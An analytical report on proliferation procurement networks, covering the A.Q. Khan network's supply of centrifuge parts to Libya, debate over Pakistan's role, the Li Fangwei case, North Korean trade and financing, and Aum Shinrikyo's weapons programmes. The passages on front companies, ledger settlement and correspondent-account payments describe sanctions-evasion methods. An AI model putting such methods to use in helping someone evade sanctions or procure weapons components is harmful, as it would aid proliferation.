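SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff. Tahir's order was worth about RM13 million (then $3.4 million), and the factory sent the goods to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. According to Albright and Hinderstein, SCOPE made about 15% of all the components meant for Libya. The Libyan business brought in an estimated $50–100 million, so SCOPE earned only 3–7% of the total. Evidently, machining ordinary aluminium parts was cheap, and most of Libya's money went to harder components, expertise or the organisers' profits.

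Tinner took care to leave few records behind. Staff told the police that he erased technical drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, the month of the seizure, he took his personnel file and the hard disk of the computer he had used. The police still found a delivery note from August 2002, addressed to a Dubai company that Griffin was believed to have once owned. The goods had gone to a different Dubai firm on Tinner's instructions.

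The five containers that the Italians took off the BBC China held nine kinds of part, all in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo.

| Part | Number seized |
|---|---|
| Positioner | 10,549 |
| Flange | 4,525 |
| Casing | 2,208 |
| Molecular pump | 2,208 |
| Crash ring | 2,208 |
| Top end | 1,680 |
| Stationary tube | 1,056 |
| Top spacer | 608 |
| Clamp holder | 400 |
| Total | 25,442 |

The containers held 2,208 each of three parts. If each centrifuge takes one of each, that would supply these parts for 22% of the centrifuges Libya ordered. But all the parts in the containers made up only about 2.5% of the roughly one million the plant required.

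The Malaysian nuclear experts who failed to identify these parts had seen only photographs of nine of about a hundred kinds of component. None of the nine rotated, and a centrifuge is recognisable by its rotor. The Inspector General of Police added that an observer would first have to know that a secret network was supplying Libya. A customs officer who opened the boxes would have had no more information than the experts, so the seizure depended on somebody telling the Italians which ship to search.

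Accounts differ on who provided the tip. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, presented the case as an intelligence success. Leonard Weiss, in a 2010 review of David Albright's book *Peddling Peril*, contrasted this with the journalist Seymour Hersh's version, in which the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi revealed the shipment to win favour with Washington. Both versions rely on unnamed sources. Tenet's version is plausible because the CIA had agents in the network, but that does not rule out Libyan help.

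Tahir's claim that the searchers missed other cargo is right in substance. Albright and Hinderstein confirm that the BBC China was also carrying many centrifuge parts from Turkey. These parts reached Libya without being intercepted, and the Libyan government later handed them over. Albright and Hinderstein also suspect that early publicity about the seizure gave some members of the network time to destroy evidence.

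### Weapon designs and electronic files

In late 2001 or early 2002, the network gave Libya documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had done anything with them, and judged that Libya could not have made the components. The documents seem to come from Chinese help to Pakistan in the early 1980s. Albright and Hinderstein describe handwritten notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. The note-takers mocked a rival Pakistani weapons programme, which suggests that they worked for Khan.

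The inspectors found that members of the network themselves held a good deal of weapons information, some of it more up to date than a related document found in Iran. Much of the network's sensitive material, on centrifuges as well as weapons, was electronic. The IAEA called this a matter of serious concern because such files are easier to use and pass on. According to *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, someone apparently digitised the bomb designs at one of Khan's offices in Dubai, and a Swiss member of the network admitted to having bomb plans in his own office.

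Governments could count the centrifuge casings they had seized and knew roughly how many Libya had ordered, but they did not know, even roughly, how many copies of the files existed. Albright and Hinderstein feared that the centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals could become the core of a new network. No successor on the same scale has been discovered since, but that is weak evidence that nobody kept copies.

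### Iran and North Korea

In 2005 a senior IAEA official confirmed that the network had offered Iran help with centrifuges in 1987, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network*. Accounts differ on what Iran then received. Clary (2004) reports in *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* that Iran admitted to importing about 2,000 components and some subassemblies between 1985 and 1997, but denied buying any complete centrifuges. That denial contradicts Tahir's story about two containers of used machines. Albright and Hinderstein put the number of P-1 machines that went to Iran in the mid-1990s at 500. Khan also gave the Iranians what the IISS calls an "address book" of suppliers, which may have mattered more in the long run because it let them buy without him.

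Most of the evidence on North Korea comes from Khan. In a written confession, he admitted supplying the country with about two dozen centrifuges, along with drawings, technical data and some UF6. The IISS judged that this was far too few centrifuges to produce enough uranium for a bomb, but enough to serve as a template. President Bush said in February 2004 that Iran, Libya and North Korea had received designs for older and more advanced centrifuges. Kerr (2004), in *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology*, quotes the statement, which gave no quantities.

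Other sales fell through. In late 1990, soon after the invasion of Kuwait, Khan offered Iraq help with centrifuges and a weapon design. Iraqi officials suspected a sting, asked for a sample and, by their own account, received nothing.

### Khan's changing story

Khan is the obvious witness on whether Pakistan's government directed the sales, but he is a very poor one. On 10 December 2003, the day a Pakistani newspaper reported arrests at his laboratory, he wrote his wife a letter for safekeeping. Playboy's *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (2012) reports that he wrote that he had sent drawings and components to Iran at a general's request, and that another general had taken $3 million from North Korea through him and told him to hand over drawings and machines. He mentioned Libya without giving details.

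In a televised statement on 4 February 2004, Khan took all the blame, saying the activities had occurred at his behest and without authorisation. President Pervez Musharraf announced a pardon the next day. Khan withdrew the confession in May 2008. "It was not of my own free will. It was handed into my hand," he told the Guardian, as quoted in Gulf News' *Pakistan scientist Khan says nuclear confession was forced*. In June he said he had merely introduced Iran and Libya to Western businesses, according to The Financial Express' *Disgraced Pakistan atomic scientist AQ Khan recants* (2008).

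By July, Khan was accusing the army of supervising a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. *Qadeer links Musharraf to nuke delivery* (Ahmad, 2008) also reports his claim that friends had persuaded him to confess in the national interest and promised him his freedom in return. Musharraf's spokesman called all of these claims lies. In a television interview the next year, Khan boasted that he and other senior officials had guided Iran to suppliers (*Khan cites help given to Iran*, Physics Today, 2009).

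Each of Khan's accounts served his interests when he gave it. The confession won him a pardon, and the retractions began after he had spent four years under house arrest. The letter is the most interesting because he wrote it before his interrogation, but he already expected the generals to blame him and included instructions for getting his side to friendly journalists.

### What Pakistan's government knew

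The argument that Pakistani officials knew about Khan's sales rests first on how long the sales lasted and how much equipment was moved, some of it reportedly on military aircraft. Khan was also visibly rich, and bought a hotel in West Africa that he named after his wife. Two former officials implicated General Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991. Robert Oakley, a former American ambassador, said that Beg told him in 1991 of an understanding with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, under which Iran would get nuclear help in exchange for conventional weapons and oil. A former Pakistani minister said that Beg proposed selling nuclear technology to Iran.

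Christopher Clary made the most thorough case for the other side, though in 2004 he thought the evidence contradictory and neither story coherent. Help for Iran seems to have begun before Beg took over the army and continued after he left. By 1997, when Pakistan is supposed to have traded centrifuges for North Korean missiles, it already had better missile technology from China. Libya's payments were small compared with Pakistan's defence budget of nearly $3 billion a year.

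Clary also explained how officials could have missed so much. Four agencies screened ordinary staff in Pakistan's nuclear establishment, but top officials faced screening only from their own organisations, so Khan in effect vouched for himself. The officers in charge of security at his laboratory were close to retirement and hoping for jobs afterwards. Western governments did complain about Khan, but they gave no details that Pakistan could act on, and they had been trying to stop its nuclear programme for years.

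A year later, Clary (2005) concluded in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications* that Khan was "largely a rogue actor", although the export business had roots in state procurement. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted the thesis as arguing that for the state the dangers were "too great, the benefits too small". This is a good reason to doubt that the exports were deliberate government policy, but a much weaker reason to doubt that individual generals were involved, since they could have taken the money and left the country to bear the risk.

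Joshua Pollack suggested the possibility of a "coalition of the corrupt" in Arms Control Wonk's *The Media, Generals, & Passion of AQ Khan* (2010). In such a coalition, a scientist out for personal gain forms alliances of convenience with officers, who act as gatekeepers for foreign customers. Pollack said there was no way to know whether this was the case.

The IISS study reached a different judgement for each customer. On Iran, it found that Khan probably had some signal from his superiors, though no evidence of a clear order had emerged. On North Korea, it found that Pakistan's broad military cooperation with Pyongyang gave significant reason to suspect that the state at least knew. It judged the Libyan sales almost entirely private. Fitzpatrick (2007), the study's editor, told an IAEA forum in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* that Khan had been both an official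 and a businessman, and that the balance varied with the deal. Weiss, however, saw considerable evidence that the highest levels of government had approved the network's business. Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, suggested that Pakistan's leaders may have chosen not to ask so that they could deny everything to Washington.

Pakistan's government fairly clearly did not direct the sales to Libya. Libya paid, workshops outside Pakistan made most of the L-2 parts, and the large deliveries began more than a year after Khan stopped running his laboratory in 2001. The sales to Iran and North Korea are harder to classify because they included used machines that Pakistan's government had originally paid for, and someone had to clear the flights to North Korea. Officials probably knew of some of these transfers, and a few may have arranged them for their own profit, but it remains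 unproven that the state had a policy of selling centrifuges.

The Khan network was not wholly private. MacCalman (2016), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, concluded that the case confirmed that a non-state actor could procure and sell a complete nuclear weapons programme. But Khan had the support of a state laboratory for 25 years, and his most ambitious customer never received a working plant.

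### A loose network or Khan's organisation

Commentators have described the network both as loose and leaderless, as Tahir did, and as Khan's own organisation. *The Khan network*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, quotes a description of a "loosely linked" organisation, while RUSI's *The nuclear black market* describes middlemen shipping goods "with Khan controlling the operations".

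Fitzpatrick offers evidence that the network was both decentralised and dependent on Khan. At least 30 foreign companies and middlemen did business with Khan. Some acted as "sub-hubs" and some started their own deals, and the network often seemed to run without him, driven as much by his foreign partners. Yet he was the deal-maker. The IAEA's findings largely settle the matter for Libya, where the centrifuge know-how came from a single source while intermediaries coordinated deliveries and subcontracted the manufacturing. Khan was therefore the hub for designs and dealings with customers, while Tahir, whom Albright and Hinderstein describe as the chief organiser and "money man", was the hub for production and shipping. Tahir was right that nobody commanded the suppliers, but he understated his own role.

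Events after 2004 fit this picture and, to some extent, the star model. Fitzpatrick found that by 2007 nobody had replaced Khan's "one-stop shopping" and that the remaining sellers dealt in selected dual-use goods. Buying for Pakistan's own programme continued. According to Weiss, European intelligence agencies were warning companies in 2005 about a large buying spree by the programme's agents.

### Arrests and trials

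In early 2005, prosecutors or investigators in at least ten countries, from Japan to South Africa, were pursuing the Khan network. Two years later, according to the IISS, courts had convicted and imprisoned three foreign accomplices. Fitzpatrick counted around 40 people publicly linked to Khan's business, so fewer than one in ten had gone to prison.

Pakistan detained many people but had prosecuted none by 2005, and Khan, who died in 2021, never stood trial. Malaysia detained Tahir without announcing any charges. Its police concluded that SCOPE had broken no Malaysian law because the country's atomic energy act did not cover such components. According to Fitzpatrick, Griffin boasted that his shipments had always complied with the export controls then in force. He may well have been right, and supplying a dangerous customer can be prosecuted only if it breaks a law.

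South Africa made more progress because a participant talked. Police arrested Tradefin's owner, Johan Meyer, in September 2004, and he admitted knowing that the equipment was for an enrichment plant. His testimony led to other arrests, including the German businessman Gerhard Wisser. After Libya gave up its programme, Meyer and Wisser had exchanged text messages, one of which read "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all". Wisser, his company and a colleague named Geiges made a plea agreement in September 2007. The file included a statement by Tahir, so his information did eventually help to convict someone.

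The Tinners' work as CIA informants, which helped expose part of the network, complicated their prosecution in Switzerland. Because of that work, the drawings Urs Tinner erased may survive elsewhere. Weiss reports that the American government protested against a possible prosecution and that the Swiss government tried and failed to prevent the evidence from being assembled. In 2012 a Swiss court convicted Friedrich, Urs and Marco Tinner under an agreement that spared them further time in prison.

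## Comparisons of cases: state-run procurement and private suppliers

Khan's business with Libya was mostly private, but he had made many of the contacts for it while buying for Pakistan's bomb programme. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea all needed foreign goods for their weapons programmes and left part of the buying to private people and companies. To judge how far a government controlled a purchase, it helps to ask who started it, who paid, who risked getting caught, which state resources the buyers used, and who could have stopped it.

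### Four government programmes

In early 1975 a buyer for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission gave a manager at the West German company NTG a long list of what the programme needed. NTG supplied what it could and approached other firms for the rest. Boureston and Russell report that in 1985 NTG exported a plant for recovering tritium, a form of hydrogen that can boost a nuclear explosion, and described it in the licence papers as a heavy-water purifier.

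The West German state owned 90% of another of Pakistan's suppliers, the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre. The centre's scientists trained Pakistani colleagues and passed on parts for mass spectrometers, which measure enrichment. The foreign ministry in Bonn forwarded American intelligence about illegal transfers to Pakistan, but the economics ministry let the exports continue.

Pakistan's private agents risked prosecution. Abdul Aziz Khan, a Canadian of Pakistani origin, worked with two associates from two small shops. They bought and repackaged inverters, which feed high-frequency current to centrifuge motors, and sent nine shipments to Kahuta before the authorities caught them.

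Iraq built a similar system after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Its Ministry of Industry and Military Industrialization worked through embassies, intelligence services and front companies, and the commercial attaché in Bonn looked for German firms that might sell. H+H Metalform accepted Iraq as a half-owner because banks had refused to lend to the company. Between 1987 and 1990, the company supplied Iraq with about $25 million worth of machine tools and equipment for rockets and ballistic missiles. The German licensing office approved nearly all of these exports based on declarations that the machines would make products such as gas cylinders and lamp posts.

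Karl Heinz Schaab worked on a much smaller scale. He had been an engineer at MAN, which supplied rotors to the European enrichment consortium Urenco, and left because he felt passed over for promotion. His own small firm was often short of work. Schaab sold Iraq carbon-fibre rotors and technical help for about $1 million in all, including classified centrifuge drawings for a reported $40,000. The drawings cost Iraq far less than one of H+H's machines, which sold for $1–2 million.

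Iran's defence ministry and atomic energy organisation bought through embassies, front companies and universities. In 1991, Sharif University in Tehran ordered centrifuge components from an Austrian firm and ring magnets from Thyssen in Germany. Iran also has bonyads, large tax-exempt foundations that seem to answer only to the Supreme Leader. German intelligence reported in 2000 that one of them was buying illegally through dealers and dummy companies in Dubai. Some of the other allegations against the foundations come from an exiled opposition group, which had a strong motive to make them. No reliable public total exists for what Iran spent.

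North Korea used travelling agents and sympathisers abroad. An association of about 1,200 Korean scientists and engineers in Japan managed several companies. In 1994, Japanese authorities discovered that a firm connected with the association had sent North Korea a mill for fine grinding. A company in Taipei reportedly shipped Japanese dual-use goods up to 14 times in 2006 and 2007, with China given as the destination. North Korea also acted as a supplier, and one of its trading companies bought pumps and pipes in Europe for a reactor that North Korean engineers were building in Syria.

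| Buyer | Who started and paid | Who bore the legal risk | State resources | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 1970s–80s | Its government | Agents and suppliers abroad | Embassies, state laboratories | Pakistan; West Germany for German exports |
| Iraq, 1981–90 | Its government | German firms and engineers | Embassies, intelligence services, state front companies | Iraq; the German licensing office |
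| Iran, since the 1980s | Government bodies and foundations | Dealers and suppliers abroad | Embassies, universities | Iran's leaders; the dealers' host governments |
| North Korea, since the 1970s | Its government | Foreign trading firms | Diplomats, state banks | North Korea; China for firms on its soil |

Governments started and paid for the purchases in all four programmes. The participants differed in whether they took the risk and whether they could refuse, even within a single programme. Iraq's attaché was an official under orders, H+H was a private company with a state shareholder, and Schaab could have turned the Iraqis away at any time without anyone in Baghdad being able to punish him.

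"State-sponsored" and "non-state" are therefore the ends of a scale. At one end, officials place the order, pay, transport the goods and can cancel the operation; at the other, a government is only a customer. Ownership is a poor guide to where a supplier falls on this scale. In the mid-2000s, RUSI estimated that more than 30 Chinese companies and institutions were involved in North Korean arms procurement. Most were state-owned, but a state-owned firm can sell for profit without instructions from its government.

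### Li Fangwei

After Khan's network, the best-documented private supplier to a state is probably Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman also known as Karl Lee. He controlled a group of industrial companies in eastern China, including a metals trader called LIMMT. According to the US Department of Justice, Li long supplied Iran's Defense Industries Organization and Aerospace Industries Organization and was a principal contributor to the country's ballistic missile programme. The alleged goods included gyroscopes, graphite cylinders and high-strength steel. Li has never stood trial, so no court has tested these accusations.

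The US Treasury blacklisted LIMMT in 2006 and Li in 2009. Prosecutors say he responded by building up a set of front companies, through which he made more than 165 transactions in US dollars, worth about $8.5 million in total, between 2006 and 2014. The average was about $50,000 per transaction, an unremarkable sum for a metals trader. In 2014 the Justice Department announced a federal indictment and the seizure of $6.9 million, and the State Department offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

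The seizure equaled about 80% of the dollar transactions that prosecutors had identified. Losing that much should have ruined Li if those transactions were most of his business, but his network kept trading. He probably did much more business in other currencies or through companies that investigators had not found.

Li's side sold to Iranian state bodies and bore the legal risk. The public record contains no evidence that China's government ordered or paid for the sales, but it tolerated Li for years when it could have stopped them. American officials in Beijing first urged China to act in about 2006, according to The Daily Beast's *Tehran's Chinese Missile Man*. After the 2014 indictment, RFE/RL reported, China's foreign ministry rejected the charges and objected to the United States applying its own law to Chinese citizens.

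China may eventually have lost patience with Li. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) describes a German documentary whose makers looked for him in Dalian. His older brother could not reach him, and a neighbour said he was in jail. The film-makers concluded that Li may have been arrested in 2019, but their evidence is circumstantial.

Even if Li was arrested, the business carried on. American prosecutors accuse an associate, Xiangjiang Qiao, of conspiring between March 2019 and September 2022 to supply Iran with isostatic graphite, a dense material that withstands the heat in rocket nozzles and on the tips of missile warheads. Qiao allegedly worked for Sinotech Dalian, a graphite manufacturer that the United States blacklisted in 2014. Li's younger brother owns 76% of the company. If Li was the hub of the network, he was easy to replace, because a relative and an employee already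 had the factory and, it seems, the customers.

In a case similar to Li's, the US Department of Justice alleges that several Chinese nationals used front companies from 2007 to 2020 to send American electronics to Iranian organizations linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

### When governments supply the technology themselves

Li sold materials and components. Governments have sometimes given other governments far more, and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied when they do so. He examined "sensitive" assistance, meaning bomb fuel, weapon designs, or the technology to enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel.

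Kroenig's reasoning starts from the fact that a country with nuclear weapons is dangerous to invade. This matters most to governments that could otherwise invade it, so they lose more from its getting the bomb than weaker governments do. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, tested the idea on a new data set of sensitive transfers. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) summarises the findings, which cover 1951 to 2000:

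- The more powerful a state is relative to the possible recipient, the less likely it is to help.
- States are more likely to help a country with which they share an enemy.
- States that depend on a superpower, or are otherwise open to its pressure, are less likely to help anyone.
- Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are also less likely to help, while economic motives seem to matter little.

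A companion article, *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), examined whether sensitive nuclear assistance affects a country's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons. Nine countries acquired them between 1945 and 2000, and three of those, Israel, China and Pakistan, had received such assistance. Kroenig found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as were countries above a certain level of industrial development.

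Three successes are very few for a statistical study, and the other six countries succeeded without such help. Recipients may have differed from other countries in ways that are hard to measure, such as determination. The theory also fits some cases better than others. The Soviet Union shared a long land border with China and was much stronger, so by Kroenig's first condition it should have been reluctant to help. It helped anyway, which fits the common-enemy condition, since both countries saw the United States as an enemy.

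Kroenig counts Khan's transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea as Pakistani assistance, although who authorised them is disputed. At a 2010 discussion with Kroenig, summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing the Hype* (2010), David Albright argued that the centrifuge transfers to North Korea had some higher-level support, but that those to Libya and most of those to Iran did not.

If Albright is right, some of the deals in which money mattered most were not state assistance. Kroenig's finding about economic motives would then hold for governments but provide little evidence about private sellers. Reclassifying those deals would probably strengthen his other result, because Libya and Iran currently count as countries that received state help but did not have the bomb by 2000.

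| Supplier and recipient | What the recipient got | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| France to Israel, about 1959–65 | Reactor, reprocessing plant, weapon design, training, places at French nuclear tests | First weapon by 1967 |
| Soviet Union to China, 1958–60 | Key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants, training | First test in 1964 |
| China to Pakistan, 1981–86 | Weapon design, enrichment technology, enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs | First weapon assembled around 1990 |
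| German firms and engineers to Iraq, 1987–90 | Machine tools, rotors, centrifuge drawings, technical help | No weapon |

France built whole plants for Israel, and China gave Pakistan bomb fuel, while the German sellers supplied Iraq only with machines, parts and drawings. The Soviet Union also supplied parts, but these were key components of China's enrichment and reprocessing plants. Governments could also send people for as long as they were needed. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully working, which is how tacit knowledge passes between countries. Schaab, an engineer with a small firm, helped install a test rotor in a Baghdad laboratory, but he could not train the workforce of a whole industry. Governments with a strategic reason to help also often charged little or nothing.

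The comparison is rough, because Pakistan received both kinds of help. It began buying parts from European companies in the 1970s, and Kroenig's data on transfers between states leave those purchases out. Nobody can say what Chinese help would have achieved without them. Iraq's suppliers also had much less time to succeed than France did, because war and inspections ended Iraq's programme after 1990.

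### Counting North Korea's trading partners

Case studies cannot show how many firms a government depends on. C4ADS, a research organisation in Washington, tried to find out for North Korea by examining all its recorded trade with China, which made up about 85% of its foreign trade. Its report, *Risky Business* (Thompson, 2017), counted 5,233 Chinese companies that had traded with North Korea between 2013 and 2016. By comparison, 67,163 Chinese companies exported to South Korea in 2016 alone.

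Thompson measured concentration by the largest firms' share of trade. In 2016 the top ten Chinese importers of North Korean goods accounted for just under 30% of the total, and the largest, a coal importer in the border city of Dandong, had 9.2%. Thompson also found that seven firms from the yearly top tens were linked through directors, shareholders or contact details. Together they sent North Korea $737 million of goods in four years, 5.6% of China's exports there.

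Thompson concluded from this that the system was "centralized, limited, and vulnerable", and that action against several key firms at once could in theory bring it down. The data support "limited" much better than "centralized". Closing the top ten importers would have left 70% of the import trade with other companies, some of which would have wanted the extra business.

This was mostly lawful trade in coal and ordinary goods, whereas weapons programmes need small quantities of particular items. Thompson searched the records for customs codes that might cover missile-related goods and found shipments worth $2,529, $10,500, $17,600 and $790,000. A company could send any of these without ranking anywhere near the top ten, so a firm's revenue is a poor guide to whether it supplies a weapons programme.

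The stronger evidence of centralisation comes from a single company, Dandong Hongxiang. It did more than $500 million of trade with North Korea in about five years, and its chairwoman controlled 43 businesses. It also gave a blacklisted North Korean bank access to dollars. But Hongxiang had Chinese owners and a large business of its own, and China's authorities could act against it, as they did in September 2016, so Thompson goes too far in arguing that such firms are North Korean "regime assets" rather than Chinese companies. Hongxiang belongs somewhere in the middle of the scale, closer to the state end than Li.

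The system survived the loss of Hongxiang, although governments never tried to remove all the important firms at once. RUSI's *Shopping for Mass Destruction*, written after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, found that North Korea still depended on foreign technology and on procurement networks to get it.

### What the financier does

Jonathan Brewer, who studied proliferation finance at King's College London, divides the process into three stages. A government first raises money for its programme, then moves it into the international financial system without revealing its source, and then pays for the goods. A financier is most useful in the second stage, because a foreign supplier wants dollars or euros from a bank account that does not look suspicious.

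American prosecutors allege that Hongxiang used a ledger to settle North Korean trade without moving money across the border. Suppose Hongxiang sells $1 million of North Korean coal in China and keeps the money, while a ministry in Pyongyang wants $1 million worth of pumps. One of Hongxiang's front companies, based in Hong Kong for example, pays the pump maker, whose bank receives an ordinary payment from that company. The bank in Pyongyang then credits the coal exporter and debits the ministry, and Hongxiang makes the matching entries in its own books.

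Most foreign banks cannot settle dollar payments themselves, so they keep accounts at American banks, known as correspondent accounts. A dollar payment between two companies in Asia may therefore pass through New York and leave a record there of the amount, the date and the names of the sender, the recipient and their banks. Hongxiang used at least 22 companies to move almost $75 million through the American financial system in this way.

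Correspondent accounts also give the United States funds to seize. Li's money was in Chinese banks, beyond the reach of American courts, so the authorities took an equivalent sum from those banks' accounts in the United States. Prosecutors did not accuse the banks of wrongdoing. A supplier who is paid in cash or another currency avoids this risk, but cash is awkward to move in large amounts and not every seller will take it.

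The payment record does not show what the money bought. In Qiao's case, prosecutors point to two transfers of several thousand dollars each, which a bank clerk would have had no reason to connect with missiles. The connection can also be difficult to prove in court. Chinpo, a shipping company in Singapore, held between $3.6 million and $6.8 million for North Korean organisations from 2008 to 2012 and made payments for them. In 2017 Singapore's High Court upheld Chinpo's conviction for running an unlicensed remittance business. It overturned the company's conviction under the North Korea sanctions because the prosecution had not proved that the money could reasonably be used to benefit the nuclear programme directly.

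Most governments are bad at stopping these payments, according to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) reports that only 16% of 194 countries and territories were highly or substantially effective at applying the UN's financial sanctions on proliferation. The share was 45% among FATF's 38 members and 10% among the other 156.

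FATF sorts evasion into four types: using intermediaries, hiding who owns a company, using virtual assets such as cryptocurrency, and exploiting shipping. It names North Korea as the most significant actor. Cryptocurrency has changed the fundraising stage in particular. North Korea stole $1.5 billion from the exchange ByBit in February 2025, three times what Hongxiang's trade with the country was worth over about five years. Theft lets North Korea raise money without selling anything to customers, but it still needs intermediaries to convert the stolen cryptocurrency into money that a supplier will accept.

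FATF based its typologies largely on cases that governments submitted, so they describe schemes that were detected. It found no agreed estimate of the total sums involved. The formal ratings have a narrower scope than the report's title suggests. They cover only UN sanctions, so they don't measure how well a country enforces export controls on goods such as AI chips. In June 2025 that scope excluded Iran and Russia, though the report discusses both. UN sanctions on Iran returned that September.

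### What sanctions lists and company records miss

Sanctions lists identify companies by name, so they can miss new ones. The firm that allegedly received Qiao's payments in 2020 and 2021 had not appeared in any public source on the network until prosecutors unsealed the indictment in 2023. Lists can also make a network look larger than it is. The United States blacklisted eight more "entities" connected with Li in April 2014, but King's College London's *Wanted* (2014) found that Chinese databases suggested only four companies behind them. The number of names on a list is therefore a poor measure of a network. Addresses can be more useful. Many of Li's front companies gave the same address as LIMMT or a nearly identical one.

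Company registers name the official owners and directors, who may be acting for somebody else, and they can also show links between companies that may mean nothing. Thompson found one email address in the filings of four companies, two belonging to an exporter of possible dual-use goods and two to the owner of the big coal importer. The address might point to a shared business or only a shared accountant, and Thompson cautioned that it did not prove collusion.

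Customs records have the opposite weakness. They describe the goods, but only in broad categories. The $790,000 shipment came under a code for radio navigation equipment, which covers both missile guidance devices and car navigation systems. Customs records also omit smuggled goods. NCNK's *China-DPRK Trade* reports that recorded trade between China and North Korea shrank after 2015 as sanctions tightened, but the real decline may have been smaller because smuggling grew rapidly. A count like Thompson's would now miss more of the trade than it did in 2017.

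## Case studies of armed groups and sects as buyers

In the earlier cases, the final customer was a government. Armed groups and sects also try to obtain advanced technology, but they have no embassies to buy through and usually no lawful reason to own the equipment. Much of the systematic evidence on how they fare comes from START, a terrorism research centre led by the University of Maryland.

### The START comparison

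START published its case studies as *Designing Danger* (2016), a special issue of the Journal of Strategic Security edited by the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, supported the work. In the introduction, Ackerman (2016) argued that researchers had rarely compared how violent groups take on "complex engineering" and what makes them succeed or fail. The term evidently covers anything hard for a group in hiding to build, because the cases include tunnels and a radio system as well as nerve agents.

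| Group | What it tried to build | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan | Nuclear and chemical weapons | No nuclear weapon; two large nerve agent attacks that killed 19 people by the 1995 count |
| FARC, Colombia | Submarines for smuggling cocaine | Vessels that travel fully under water with over 10 tons of cargo |
| Los Zetas, Mexico | An encrypted radio network | Coverage from Texas to Guatemala |
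| Hamas, Gaza | Attack tunnels into Israel | More than 30 tunnels by August 2014 |
| Provisional IRA, Northern Ireland | Mortars | Working weapons |
| Khan network | Centrifuge plants for sale | Components delivered, but no working plant in Libya |

The studies covered why a group decided to build something, how it built it, and how well the result worked. Watkins and James (2016), for example, examined why Hamas dug tunnels, what conditions made this possible, and how effective the tunnels were against the Israeli army. Khan's network differs from the other cases because it sold weapons technology to governments and had no plans to use it.

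The cases were chosen partly for convenience. According to START's *Intern team authors peer-reviewed journal article on Hamas*, the tunnel study team listed possible groups, then narrowed the list by how much literature existed and how interesting the case looked. This favours groups that built something impressive or failed spectacularly over groups that gave up after a couple of months, which are unlikely to have left any literature.

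### Aum Shinrikyo's money and purchases

Aum Shinrikyo began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert an apocalypse and later that they should hasten it. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek traces the last step in this shift to the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and more in Russia.

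Aum's members gave it their savings and sometimes their houses. The group also sold Asahara's bathwater at $20 a small bottle, ran noodle restaurants and computer shops, and extracted $9.2 million from one community in return for leaving town. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) cites a Japanese government estimate that Aum's assets exceeded 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion. ICT's *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo* gives a range of $300 million to $1 billion.

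Japanese newspapers reported that Aum had paid foreign companies more than $400 million in three years. About $300 million went to a Taiwanese supplier of computers and parts, and nearly all the rest went to other computer companies. Aum presumably bought most of these goods to sell in its shops. Bleek mentions only "millions of dollars" for the unconventional weapons, so comparing their meagre results with the cult's entire fortune exaggerates how much money it wasted on them.

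Asahara organised the cult like a government, with 24 ministries and agencies. The science ministry had over 300 members under Hideo Murai, a physicist who had done research at Kobe Steel. Its leading chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, reportedly joined because Aum had better laboratories than his university. Kiyohide Hayakawa, the construction minister, did much of a broker's work, buying land, technology and military hardware and supervising operations in Russia, Australia and the United States. Aum obtained a military transport helicopter from Russia, as well as rifles and equipment to make more. In Australia, it bought land where it hoped to find uranium.

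Aum tried to steal what it could not buy. Members broke into a laser laboratory of the electronics company NEC and a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries factory. When police arrested a suspect in the NEC burglary, they found floor plans of six electronics firms and the names of dozens of Aum members who worked for electronics and chemical companies. These employees had a religious reason to take risks that a commercial broker would have to pay an insider to take.

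The cult's ordinary businesses provided cover for its purchases, much as front companies do. After police found its chemical stockpiles in March 1995, Asahara said the chemicals were for legitimate manufacturing. Chemists whom the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations consulted did not believe him.

### What Aum achieved

Aum planned to make up to 1,000 rifles, and police said that more than 100 members worked on them, but officers found only some finished guns and parts. The nuclear programme produced nothing. Aum also attempted at least nine biological attacks, all of which failed, according to a 1998 New York Times investigation cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. One member fell into a tank of supposedly deadly toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

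Aum killed people with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, near the lodgings of three judges who were about to rule against it, and seven people died. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing twelve people and injuring about 5,500 by the subcommittee's count that year. Experts told the subcommittee that tens of thousands could have died if Aum had made fewer mistakes.

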